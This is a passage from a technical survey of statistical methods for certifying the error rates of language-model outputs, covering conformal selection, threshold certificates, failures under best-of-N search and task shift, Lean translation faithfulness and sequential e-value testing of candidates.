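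The rule was most restrictive in a genetics trial. CRISPR gene editing uses short RNA guides to direct an enzyme to cut the genome at a chosen place, and a poor guide also causes cuts elsewhere. *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (Malekpouri and Lotfi, 2026) used laboratory results for ten guides, with at most seven available for calibration in any split. The smallest possible p-value was 0.125, which rules out any release at a target false discovery rate of 10%. At a 20% target, a release would have to include at least 62.5% of the candidates. Conformal selection released nothing in at least 96.7% of splits at either target. To release a single guide from a pool of 2,000 at the 10% target, it would need 19,999 tested guides.

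Malekpouri and Lotfi also compared conformal selection with a plain threshold tuned on the calibration data. The tuned threshold accepted about twice as many candidates and exceeded the error target in 37% to 47% of splits. When it was limited to accepting the same number of candidates as conformal selection, the two methods had the same average error. The conformal guarantee leads to a stricter threshold but does not improve the ranking of candidates.

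Randomised p-values partly avoid the floor. Suppose a new answer outscores all nine wrong calibration answers. Its ordinary p-value is 0.10, so a test at 5% can never release it. A randomised p-value is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.10, so the test releases the answer half of the time. The 5% guarantee still holds, because a wrong answer outscores all nine with probability 10% and is then released half of the time. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate if each answer gets its own independent draw and the wrong answers are exchangeable with the calibration set. They also show that giving the smallest draws to the highest-scoring answers can invalidate even a single p-value. A random draw adds no information about whether an answer is correct, and Deng and Fu conclude that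 randomisation does not generally replace a larger calibration set.

### Valid overall, wrong when issued

A threshold certificate fails with probability at most $\delta$ over all calibration sets, including those that lead to no certificate. An operator acts only on the certificates that the procedure issues. Let $P_{\text{fire}}$ be the probability that it issues one. Every failure involves an issued certificate, so

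$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{issued})=\frac{P(\text{issued and wrong})}{P_{\text{fire}}}\le\frac{\delta}{P_{\text{fire}}}.$$

If $\delta$ = 0.10 and the procedure issues a certificate half the time, up to 20% of issued certificates may be wrong. If it issues one 10% of the time or less, all of them may be wrong. For example, a procedure could ignore the data, certify everything with probability 10%, and otherwise abstain. This procedure is valid at $\delta$ = 0.10, but every certificate it issues is wrong when the base error exceeds the target.

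Real test sets are too small to show whether a given certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated verifier scores from normal distributions, where the true selective error is known. Each row of the table uses 20,000 simulated calibration sets and the Bonferroni search over up to 20 thresholds.

| AUC | Graded answers | Base error | Target | Certificate issued | Issued and wrong | Wrong when issued |
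|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 154 | 16% | 12% | 55.8% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 0.71 | 154 | 16% | 12% | 11.2% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 0.71 | 154 | 16% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 0.76 | 78 | 22% | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |

The failure rate over all calibration sets is far below the permitted 10% in every row, but most of the certificates issued in the last two rows are wrong. This is because of the floor, which at a target of 8% requires at least 64 released answers without an error, or 42% of the 154. In the third setting, the best-scoring 42% of answers have a true error rate of about 7%, so the probability of 64 right answers in a row is below 1%. The few calibration sets that produce such a run do so by luck, and the same luck can lead to a certificate for a threshold whose true error rate is slightly above 8%.

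Most of the wrong certificates were only slightly off. In the settings with enough failures to judge, the median true error was 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, so a wrong certificate for 8% would typically mean a true error rate of 8.3% to 9%. These figures are for ordinary samples from the same source, and Balaji found larger excesses after a best-of-N search.

Average coverage does not reveal the problem, and neither does average error if abstentions count as zero error. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* also certifies a minimum coverage, but this does not help, because the minimum applies to the chosen rule and does not measure how often the search finds a rule. Balaji recommends reporting $P_{\text{fire}}$ next to coverage.

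### Starting the search at the floor

The Bonferroni correction more than doubles the minimum number of answers needed, from 22 to 51 in the example. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction but can stop too soon if it begins with a very strict threshold. In Balaji's setup, the strictest threshold would have released only nine calibration answers, too few to certify any target below 23%.

Balaji's remedy is to skip the thresholds that cannot pass:

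1. Set the thresholds on separate training problems, so that they release about 2%, 4%, 6% and so on of all answers.
2. Calculate the floor for a single threshold, and multiply it by a constant between 1 and 4.
3. Start at the first threshold expected to release that many calibration answers.
4. Continue from there with fixed-sequence testing at the full level $\delta$.

The procedure has the same guarantee as ordinary fixed-sequence testing, because the thresholds, their order and the starting point do not depend on the calibration grades or scores. A search that starts exactly at the floor fails if a single released answer is wrong, so the floor is multiplied by a constant. With $\alpha=\delta=0.10$, doubling the floor to 44 answers leaves room for one error, and tripling it to 66 leaves room for three. Balaji chose the constant by simulating scores with the AUC and base error seen on the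 training problems. If the simulation is inaccurate, the procedure loses coverage but stays valid.

The new procedure released more answers than the Bonferroni search for all 21 pairs at all three targets.

| Target | Bonferroni: coverage | Bonferroni: certificate issued | Start at the floor: coverage | Start at the floor: certificate issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base error | 21% | 33% | 39% | 50% |
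| 75% of base error | 5% | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| 50% of base error | 0.4% | 1% | 3% | 7% |

At 75% of the base error, cutting the Bonferroni search to five thresholds would have raised coverage only from 5% to 7%. Testing only the starting threshold gave 10% coverage, and continuing to looser thresholds raised it to 16%.

Issuing certificates more often also lowers the bound on the share of them that can be wrong, from 100% when the issue rate is 10% to 36% when it is 28%. In the simulated settings where the procedure issued a certificate at least 40% of the time, 6% to 11% of issued certificates were wrong. The Bonferroni search had lower error rates in some of these settings because it is more cautious than $\delta$ requires.

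Using the calibration data to choose the starting threshold, by beginning at the first one that passes, raised coverage at the base-error target from 21% to 43%, but this method has no proof of validity.

### What no number of labels can change

Even with unlimited labels, a system whose base error $\mu$ exceeds the target must withhold at least a share $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of its answers, the minimum given earlier with a largest possible loss of 1. If the system releases a share $c$ with an average loss of at most $\alpha$, and each withheld answer has a loss of at most 1, then

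$$\mu\le\alpha c+(1-c),$$

and solving for $1-c$ gives the minimum. If many answers are partly wrong, even a perfect ranking falls short of it. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25. The formula gives a minimum of one third, but the best half of the answers already has an average loss of 0.25, so the system must withhold the other half.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* compared this minimum with what certificates achieve in practice. The study used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets covering finding names in text, answering questions, multiple-choice exams and extracting structured data. Up to six confidence scores per dataset and targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% brought the total to 716 combinations. Each calibration set contained 60% of a dataset, or 240 to about 2,200 graded answers. The failure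 probability was 10%.

Few combinations received a certificate. The number depended on the confidence bound, and the bounds' floors explain how they rank. The middle column of the table gives each bound's floor for one threshold and a 10% target, calculated from the study's formulas assuming every answer has zero loss.

| Confidence bound | Perfect answers needed | Combinations certified, of 716 |
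|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 51 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the observed variance | 71 | 72 |
| Betting (an e-value) | 49 | 80 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus, close to an exact binomial test | 22 | 94 |

None of the certificates from the first three bounds failed on the test data in the main split. Over five splits, each of these bounds had one failure among 261 to 409 certificates, always for the same combination. Hoeffding–Bentkus failed in 6 of 479 cases, far below the permitted 10%.

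Most certificates went to tasks where they were hardly needed. The betting method produced 80 certificates, 72 of them for the 88 combinations whose losses varied least. Extracting structured data was the easiest task, with an average loss of 3%. On NQ Open, a set of real search questions, the average loss was 80%, so meeting a 10% target required withholding at least 78% of answers. No combination received a certificate there, even with a 20% target.

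The study attributes the low numbers to base errors above the target, but this only partly explains them. The 72-billion-parameter model had a 27% error rate on TriviaQA, so a perfect verifier could have met a 10% target while releasing 81% of the answers, yet the study lists no certificate for that case.

One reason must be that the search starts at the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 calibration answers and stops at the first failure. Twenty answers, even if all are correct, are too few to meet a 10% target under any of the four bounds. The search can therefore succeed only when its first threshold releases many more, as when many answers share the top score. Starting later, as Balaji's procedure does, would remove this obstacle.

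More graded answers helped, but most combinations remained uncertified. With 10% of each dataset used for calibration, or about 40 to 360 graded answers, the betting method certified 4.2% of combinations and Hoeffding certified 1.1%. With 70%, they certified 11.9% and 7.5%. Merging several confidence scores into one did not certify any combination that the best single score had missed.

### How many answers to grade

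The number of graded answers needed for conformal selection depends on how small a release the team would accept. To release as few as $k$ of $m$ answers at a target false discovery rate of $\alpha$, the team needs at least $m/(\alpha k)-1$ graded answers. With a 10% target and a batch the size of the 700 open conjectures mentioned at the start, releasing ten answers would take at least 699 graded answers to comparable problems, and releasing one would take at least 6,999. Meeting this minimum makes a release possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the verifier must also rank the right answers high enough.

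For a threshold certificate, the verifier's quality matters most. Balaji simulated the floor-started search for a base error of 16% and a target of 12%. With a verifier AUC of 0.76, the procedure needed about 200 graded problems to issue a certificate in most cases and about 500 to release half of the answers on average. With an AUC of 0.66, it did not release half even with 3,000 problems.

A simpler calculation with the same normal score model gives a planning table. It assumes that the team fixes one threshold in advance, releases the better-scoring half of the answers, and wants an 80% chance that the binomial test certifies the threshold at $\delta$ = 0.10. The base error is again 16%.

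| AUC | True error in the better-scoring half | Graded answers for a 12% target | Graded answers for an 8% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 4.2% | about 110 | about 370 |
| 0.76 | 6.3% | about 240 | about 2,100 |
| 0.71 | 8.1% | about 550 | impossible |
| 0.66 | 10.0% | about 2,100 | impossible |

The number of labels needed grows as the inverse square of the gap between the true error and the target, so a slightly better verifier can save more grading than any refinement of the statistics. "Impossible" means the better-scoring half misses the target no matter how many answers the team grades. A stricter threshold could still meet the target, but with lower coverage.

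A team can make such a forecast before it grades the calibration set. Balaji's simulations predicted how often each of the 21 pairs would receive a certificate at 75% of the base error. The predictions ranked the pairs fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.70) but were off by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with an average certification rate of 28%.

Estimating the AUC for the forecast also requires graded answers, which cannot be reused for calibration. For the most accurate model, Balaji's training problems included only 4 to 12 wrong solutions, too few to reliably distinguish an AUC of 0.76 from one of 0.66. According to the table, an AUC of 0.76 calls for grading 240 answers, while 0.66 calls for 2,100.

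## Stress tests: searching against the verifier and changing the task

The guarantees described so far assume that released answers come from the same source as the graded ones. A team can break that assumption by drawing more candidates per prompt, which turns up answers with unusually high scores, or by moving the system to a new task. Several studies deliberately broke the assumption and measured the damage.

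### Verifiers that only accept or reject

With a pass/fail verifier, the effect of extra candidates has an exact formula. As before, $p$ is the share of candidates that are correct, and $\tau$ and $f$ are the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and incorrect ones. The probability that a random candidate is both correct and accepted is $a=p\tau$, and the probability that it is accepted is $s=p\tau+(1-p)f$, so a share $a/s$ of accepted candidates is correct.

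Now let the system draw up to N independent candidates and release the first one that passes. Candidate $k$ is right and the first to pass with probability $(1-s)^{k-1}a$, because all those before it must fail. Adding these up for $k$ from 1 to N gives

$$P(\text{system releases a right answer})=\frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that at least one candidate passes, and it is the only part of the formula that contains N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves the same formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates.

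In the first example, the verifier is used with $p$ = 1%, $\tau$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%. With N = 10, the system releases an answer to 45% of prompts and a right answer to 7%. With N = 100, it releases an answer to almost every prompt, but only 15.4% of those answers are right. With N = 1,000, nearly every prompt has at least one right candidate, but still only 15.4% of the released answers are right.

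The share of correct releases stays constant only among prompts of equal difficulty. Suppose half of the prompts are like these and the other half have $p$ = 50%. With one candidate per prompt, 14% of releases are wrong, because most of them answer easy prompts. With 100 candidates, the system also answers the hard prompts, and 45% of releases are wrong. Grades collected at a small N therefore do not carry over to a large N.

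Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Large Language Monkeys*, that drawing more samples can produce correct answers that selection methods often fail to pick. They drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from a small Llama model on 128 competition mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Accuracy after majority voting or selection by a reward model rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

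*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested pass/fail verifiers on short programming tasks. Each task's original unit tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined whether a program was correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could raise them to GPT-4o's level.

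They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if releasing a wrong program does $c$ times as much harm as releasing a right one does good. A release does more good than harm on average only if the probability that the program is right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, or 80% for $c$ = 4. Later attempts are mostly made on hard tasks, where a passing program is less likely to be right, so further attempts eventually do more harm than good even if computing is free. At $c$ = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. The models are old and the tasks simple, but the existence of a limit follows from the formula and applies to any verifier with $f>0$.

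*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, published in October 2026, measured $f$ for 17 models on one of the same benchmarks. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The result of Stroebl and colleagues appears to conflict with this because it is a share of passing programs, whereas $f$ is a share of wrong programs. A stronger model's wrong programs can pass more often yet make up a smaller share of its passing programs, because it writes far fewer wrong ones. For example, if the tests accept every right program, 12% of the passing programs are wrong for a model that is right 10% of the time with $f$ = 1.5%, compared with 3% for a model that is right 90% of the time with $f$ = 31%.

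This is another reason to measure $f$ on the system's own generator. If the verifier gives scores, a team can also adjust the threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reset the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from the larger model, about what chance would produce.

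Asking more judges can raise or lower the ceiling. Dividing the numerator and denominator of $a/s$ by $\tau$ shows that the verifier affects the ceiling only through the ratio $f/\tau$. A majority vote among judges therefore lowers the ceiling if it multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by more than the rate for right ones. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine multiplied the rate for wrong answers by 1.052 and the rate for right answers by 1.026, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. Accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points at N = 64.

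The study uses such measurements to build a planner, which estimates the rates on a graded pilot, often with 32 samples per task, and picks the combination of generator, N and verification with the highest predicted accuracy. On unseen tasks, the best version of this planner came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. One such rule discarded software patches with a verifier score below 0.5. With a single attempt per issue, it lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it threw away good patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. The planner maximises expected accuracy but gives no bound on error, so its choice still needs a certificate.

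### Proof checkers and the wrong question

A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs of the formal statement it receives. So $f=0$ in the formula, which means every accepted proof is correct however small $p$ is, and drawing more candidates can only help. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the question a person asked in ordinary language.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. The theorem says that there is some point $x$ where the function's value is at least as high as at every other point $y$. If a translation swaps the order of "some" and "every", it says only that for every $y$ there is some $x$ where the value is at least as high. This is true of any function, since $x$ can be $y$ itself, and Lean would accept the one-line proof. A translation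 that omits the non-empty condition is less dangerous, because the resulting statement is false and has no proof.

Mistranslations are common enough to matter. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate statements into Lean. Of its translations, 29.5% compiled but failed a faithfulness check by two language-model judges. Human reviewers confirmed most of these failures as real errors, which made up 23.8% of all translations.

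A translation that compiles may still have no proof. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) examined translations that do have accepted proofs. It took 626 problems with a single correct answer and searched for formal versions in which two different answers both had accepted proofs, which a faithful version would not allow. The check flagged 1.8% of problems when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements. For open-weight translators, it flagged 5.4% of statements. Only 46% of their statements had any accepted proof, so about 12% of those with a proof were unfaithful. These figures are minimums, because the check finds an error only if the prover can prove two different answers.

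Wrong reasoning is also more likely to be mistranslated than right reasoning. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was that the system corrected a small slip, such as a missing matrix transpose, because the Lean version would not compile with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a chatbot asked to formalise a wrong proof of a true theorem returned a different, correct proof, so its Lean code established the theorem but not the user's argument.

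For a hard problem, even rare mistranslations can account for a sizable share of accepted answers. With $p$ = 1% and $\tau$ = 90%, if one wrong answer in a thousand gets a provable but unfaithful statement, then $f$ = 0.1% and about 10% of accepted answers are wrong. An expert can remove most of this risk by reading the formal statement, which usually takes far less time than checking a proof.

### How the highest scores decide

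When the verifier gives scores, best-of-N has no fixed ceiling. Its accuracy depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are right. Replace each score by its rank $u$ among all possible answers to the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the share of answers at rank $u$ that are right. The ranks of N independent answers are uniform, so all of them lie below $u$ with probability $u^N$. The winner's rank therefore has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the accuracy of best-of-N is

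$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this identity, which earlier work had derived. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so rescaling them has no effect. As N grows, the winner becomes more likely to come from the top ranks. At N = 64, it has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of answers.

If $Q$ is smooth, one more candidate changes accuracy by

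$$V_{N+1}-V_N=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,Q'(u)\,du.$$

The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the current winner ranks below $u$ and the new candidate above it. Accuracy can therefore fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring answers are less often right over some range. If $Q$ rises and then falls, accuracy either does the same, only rises, or only falls, so the best N is the one just before accuracy first drops.

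Suppose 40% of answers are right in the bottom nine tenths of a verifier's ranking, 80% in the next 9%, and only 20% in the top 1%. A single answer is right 43% of the time. Best-of-N accuracy reaches 64% at N = 20, but falls to 42% at N = 100 and approaches 20% as N grows. Ordinary verifier tests average over all ranks, so a fault in the top 1% would barely change their results. Trials with few candidates can also miss it, because a fault confined to the top share $\delta$ can change accuracy by at most $N\delta$. A verifier that does well at N = 32 may therefore still fail at N = 1,000.

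### Light tails and heavy tails

Whether $Q$ falls at the top depends on how large the verifier's rare errors can be. Let a right answer have quality 1 and a wrong one quality 0, and let the score be quality plus an error with density $g$. An answer with score $x$ then has odds of being right equal to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{g(x-1)}{g(x)}.$$

A right answer needs an error of only $x-1$ to reach a score of $x$, while a wrong one needs an error of $x$. At very high scores, accuracy depends on how much rarer the slightly larger error is. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that best-of-N approaches when 30% of answers are right.

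| Distribution of errors | Ratio at very high scores | Limiting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | grows without limit | 100% |
| Laplace with scale 1, whose tails shrink exponentially | stays at 2.72 | 54% |
| Student's t, whose tails shrink only as a power | approaches 1 | 30% |
| Normal, but more spread out for wrong answers | approaches 0 | 0% |

With heavy tails, an extreme score is almost entirely error, so a huge search does no better than picking at random. The last row is the extreme case of the pattern described at the start, where a wrong answer eventually gets the top score because the scores of wrong answers are more spread out.

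Simulations by Gui, Shao and colleagues agree with the theory but show that the predicted decline may not appear until N is large. When errors followed a t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, average quality began to fall before N = 512 at all six correlations between score and quality that they tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512, although the theory guarantees that it eventually falls.

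They then tested 13 reward models on five tasks, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code, with 32 graded answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, the top eighth of answers was right at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in code. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 points by N = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell as soon as a second candidate was added, and the losses ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points.

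These results don't show that mathematics is safe. A search with 32 candidates barely reaches the top 3% of the ranking. In another experiment, a reward model that was given mathematics solutions without the question lost 6 points between N = 4 and N = 256. The change in input format may have contributed, because the loss was not significant when the question was masked instead of removed.

A team with graded answers can estimate $Q$ near the top and use the estimate to limit N. Gui, Shao and colleagues chose the limit on half of the data and tested it on the other half. For the six code failures, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using N = 32. The reward models' plain ranking accuracy and the tail measurement were about equally good at predicting where a limit would help, so a team that already knows its verifier ranks code badly may not need the tail measurement.

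### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Limiting N can miss correct answers that a longer search might find. An alternative is to keep searching but distrust high scores on unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. The network predicts the activations poorly for answers unlike those, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

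They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates, and trained the network only on GSM8K problems. BIG-Bench Hard, the third set in the table, consists of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics.

| Problems | Ranking by | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
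| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model with penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model with penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

At N = 512 the penalty gains 9.6 points on GSM8K, but stopping the plain search at its best N would recover most of that. The fairer comparison is 82.6% with the penalty against 79.3% for the plain search at its best N. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, so the penalty cannot make up for a verifier that is no longer informative. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In the example Yu and colleagues discuss, the answer that lost its top rank was wrong but also lacked the required final line.

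An earlier method keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to that of ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues report that it prevents the decline but rarely beats plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They also prove that their own penalty improves on best-of-N by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{\log N}$, though only for linear rewards and under strong conditions. A penalised score isn't guaranteed to lie below an answer's true quality, so their penalty gives at most a better verifier, and the answers it selects still need grading before anyone can certify them.

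### Certificates after a search

Balaji measured how search affects a certificate. Two Qwen models each wrote 32 solutions to each GSM8K problem. Balaji set the threshold using single, ordinary solutions to half of the problems, then applied it to best-of-N winners on the other half. The targets were 10% for Qwen3-4B and 16% for Qwen3.5-4B. A second version set the threshold using winners chosen the same way, which makes the certificate valid again.

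| Model and verifier | Certificates issued | Error ÷ target, N = 1 | Error ÷ target, N = 8 | Error ÷ target, N = 32 | Coverage with winners, N = 1 | Coverage with winners, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, word probabilities | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, word probabilities | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.9% | 0.2% |
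| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 8.7% | 22.2% |

"Certificates issued" and the three error columns refer to the threshold from ordinary solutions. In the worst case, about 15% of released winners were wrong under a certificate with a 10% limit. The best of many wrong answers clears a threshold far more often than a single wrong answer does.

An operator who looked only at the overall failure rate would have missed the problem. Most splits produced no certificate, so the error exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all splits, within the permitted 10%. The figure of 1.52 comes from about 45 splits of the same 243 problems, so its size is uncertain, but three of the four pairs moved in the same direction.

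Calibrating on winners restored the guarantee but reduced coverage to 0.5% or less for three of the four pairs. Coverage for those pairs had been only 2% to 5% even at N = 1, because the calibration sets held just 74 and 122 problems. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out certifying winners with more labels. Coverage more than doubled for the fourth pair, where the search lowered the base error to 12%, below the 16% target.

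### Moving to a new task

Changing the task can do more harm than searching against the verifier. Balaji kept the verifiers and thresholds from GSM8K and applied them to science questions, common-sense questions and logic puzzles, giving 72 combinations of model, task and verifier. The target was each model's base error on GSM8K. The error among released answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task's base error was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below.

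The 27 successes can't be credited to the certificates, because releasing every answer would also have met the target. In the median case, the error rate among released answers was 94% of the new task's base error rate, so the verifier was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B, for example, got 63% of the logic puzzles wrong. Its probe released about a third of the answers, and 62% of those were wrong, against a target of 34%. A few verifiers did transfer to the new task. Qwen3.5-4B's word probabilities cut the error rate on common-sense questions from 20% to 10%, but released only 5% of the answers.

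*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, from June 2026, found much the same. It applied thresholds set on one dataset for finding names in text to two others, and thresholds set on trivia questions to real search queries. With a 10% target, the average loss among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Smaller changes also caused failures. Fixed thresholds calibrated on the earlier part of a dataset and tested on the later part missed the target in 15 of 25 cases.

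Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not help. The study tried seven step sizes, and each also failed on 14 of the 16 transfers. But the rule as printed lowers the threshold after errors, which releases more answers, so unless the code had the opposite sign, this failure is little evidence about adaptive thresholds in general. The tasks were also hard for any method, with an average loss over all answers of 40% to 84%. At 84%, even a perfect verifier would have to withhold at least 82% of answers.

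The adaptive rule also has a weaker goal, because it targets an average loss that counts withheld answers as zero. Like the FDR of a single answer, this average can be low even when most released answers are wrong.

A monitor that receives a grade for every answer did better. It keeps a separate running bet for each threshold, as in the e-processes described earlier, and releases answers only while the accumulated grades support the target. It never exceeded the target in the 16 transfers. A monitor can achieve that on tasks this hard by withholding nearly every answer, so its release rate of 65% to 97% on easier streams where the target was achievable is more informative.

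The monitor needs grades for the answers it withholds as well as for those it releases. The study proves that grades on released answers alone are not enough if the task can change arbitrarily. A system with only those grades has no information about its accuracy on the new task until it releases an answer. If every answer on that task is wrong, the first release breaks the guarantee, so the system can only be sure of keeping the guarantee by never releasing anything. Benchmarks supply the missing grades from an answer key, but on a research problem each grade requires an expert's time or a new test of the candidate.

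## Gathering new evidence on each candidate

The certificates so far judge a candidate mainly by how similar ones did in the past. A team can instead test the candidate itself. Suppose a search through thousands of programs returns one that passed all 100 inputs the search tried. It may be a good program, or the luckiest of many mediocre ones. If the team now runs it on new random inputs, luck in the search can't affect the results, because the search had no access to those inputs. Each new run passes with probability equal to the program's true pass rate.

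He, Wu and colleagues (2026) state the principle in *The price of knowing how a network computes*: "Evidence about a candidate starts when the candidate is proposed". Their candidates are small sets of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. In each trial, they take two prompts that call for different answers. They replace the chosen heads' outputs on the first prompt with those from the second, and check whether the model switches to the second answer. A typical claim is that some set of at most three heads causes the switch on more than 90% of prompts.

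Across ten training runs of a small language model, 855 such claims were false for every set of heads the search had proposed. The search's own estimates, from 256 pairs of prompts, would have supported 151 of them. A second rule measured each set on 100 new, randomly drawn pairs and accepted the claim if any set scored above the threshold. It still accepted false claims in 12% of cases, and in 38% of cases where the true rate fell short of the threshold by two points or less. An e-process on random pairs accepted a false claim in only 163 of 171,000 simulated audits.

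### One candidate against a pass rate

The null hypothesis is that the candidate's pass rate $\mu$ is at most a threshold $\tau$. Choose a higher rate $q$ to bet on, and start with a wealth of 1. Multiply the wealth by $q/\tau$ after each pass and by $(1-q)/(1-\tau)$ after each failure. The expected factor is

$$\mu\frac{q}{\tau}+(1-\mu)\frac{1-q}{1-\tau}=1+\frac{(\mu-\tau)(q-\tau)}{\tau(1-\tau)},$$

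which is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, the team can therefore test for as long as it likes and accept the candidate once the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

With $\tau$ = 90%, $q$ = 95% and $\alpha$ = 0.05, a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.056 and a failure halves it. Reaching 20 takes 56 passes in a row, and each failure adds about 13 to the passes needed. Betting on $q$ = 100% would take only 29 passes, but a single failure would permanently reduce the wealth to zero. The team can divide its initial wealth among several values of $q$ and add up the results, so it does not have to guess the best one.

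He and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average number of trials needed by any test that is sure to accept a good candidate eventually. For a threshold of 90% and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the limit is as follows:

| True pass rate | Trials needed on average, at least |
|---|---|
| 99% | 42 |
| 95% | 180 |
| 92% | 1,260 |
| 91% | 5,200 |

Halving a small distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. In the ten training runs, the actual tests took a median of 2.3 times as many trials as the lower limit.

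### Candidates that arrive during the search

A search usually proposes many candidates, and nobody knows in advance how many. He and colleagues give the $j$-th candidate a weight of

$$\omega_j=\frac{1}{j(j+1)}$$

when the search proposes it. These weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they never add up to more than 1. Let $E_j$ be the candidate's wealth, counting only trials made after its proposal. The combined evidence is

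$$E=1+\sum_j\omega_j(E_j-1),$$

where the sum runs over the candidates proposed so far. A new candidate enters with $E_j=1$, so adding it changes nothing at first. If every candidate is at or below the threshold, no later trial can raise $E$ on average, and $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds for any search method, even one that uses the test results to decide what to propose next, as long as it has no access to the inputs of future trials. A candidate that the search modifies after testing counts as a new one and starts again at 1.

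When $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$, the team may conclude that *some* candidate exceeds the threshold. To release the $j$-th candidate, it can require that candidate's own wealth to reach $j(j+1)/\alpha$. A bad $j$-th candidate then has probability at most $\alpha/(j(j+1))$ of being released. These bounds sum to at most $\alpha$, so the chance of ever releasing a bad candidate is at most $\alpha$.

The number of trials needed per candidate grows moderately over a long search. At $\alpha$ = 0.05, the required wealth is 40 for the first candidate, 2,200 for the tenth and about 20 million for the thousandth. Wealth grows exponentially with the number of trials, so reaching these levels takes about 220, 460 and 1,000 trials if the true pass rate is 95% and the threshold is 90%. A team can save trials by having a verifier, even an unreliable one, rank the candidates first, since a bad ranking wastes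 time but can't invalidate the result.

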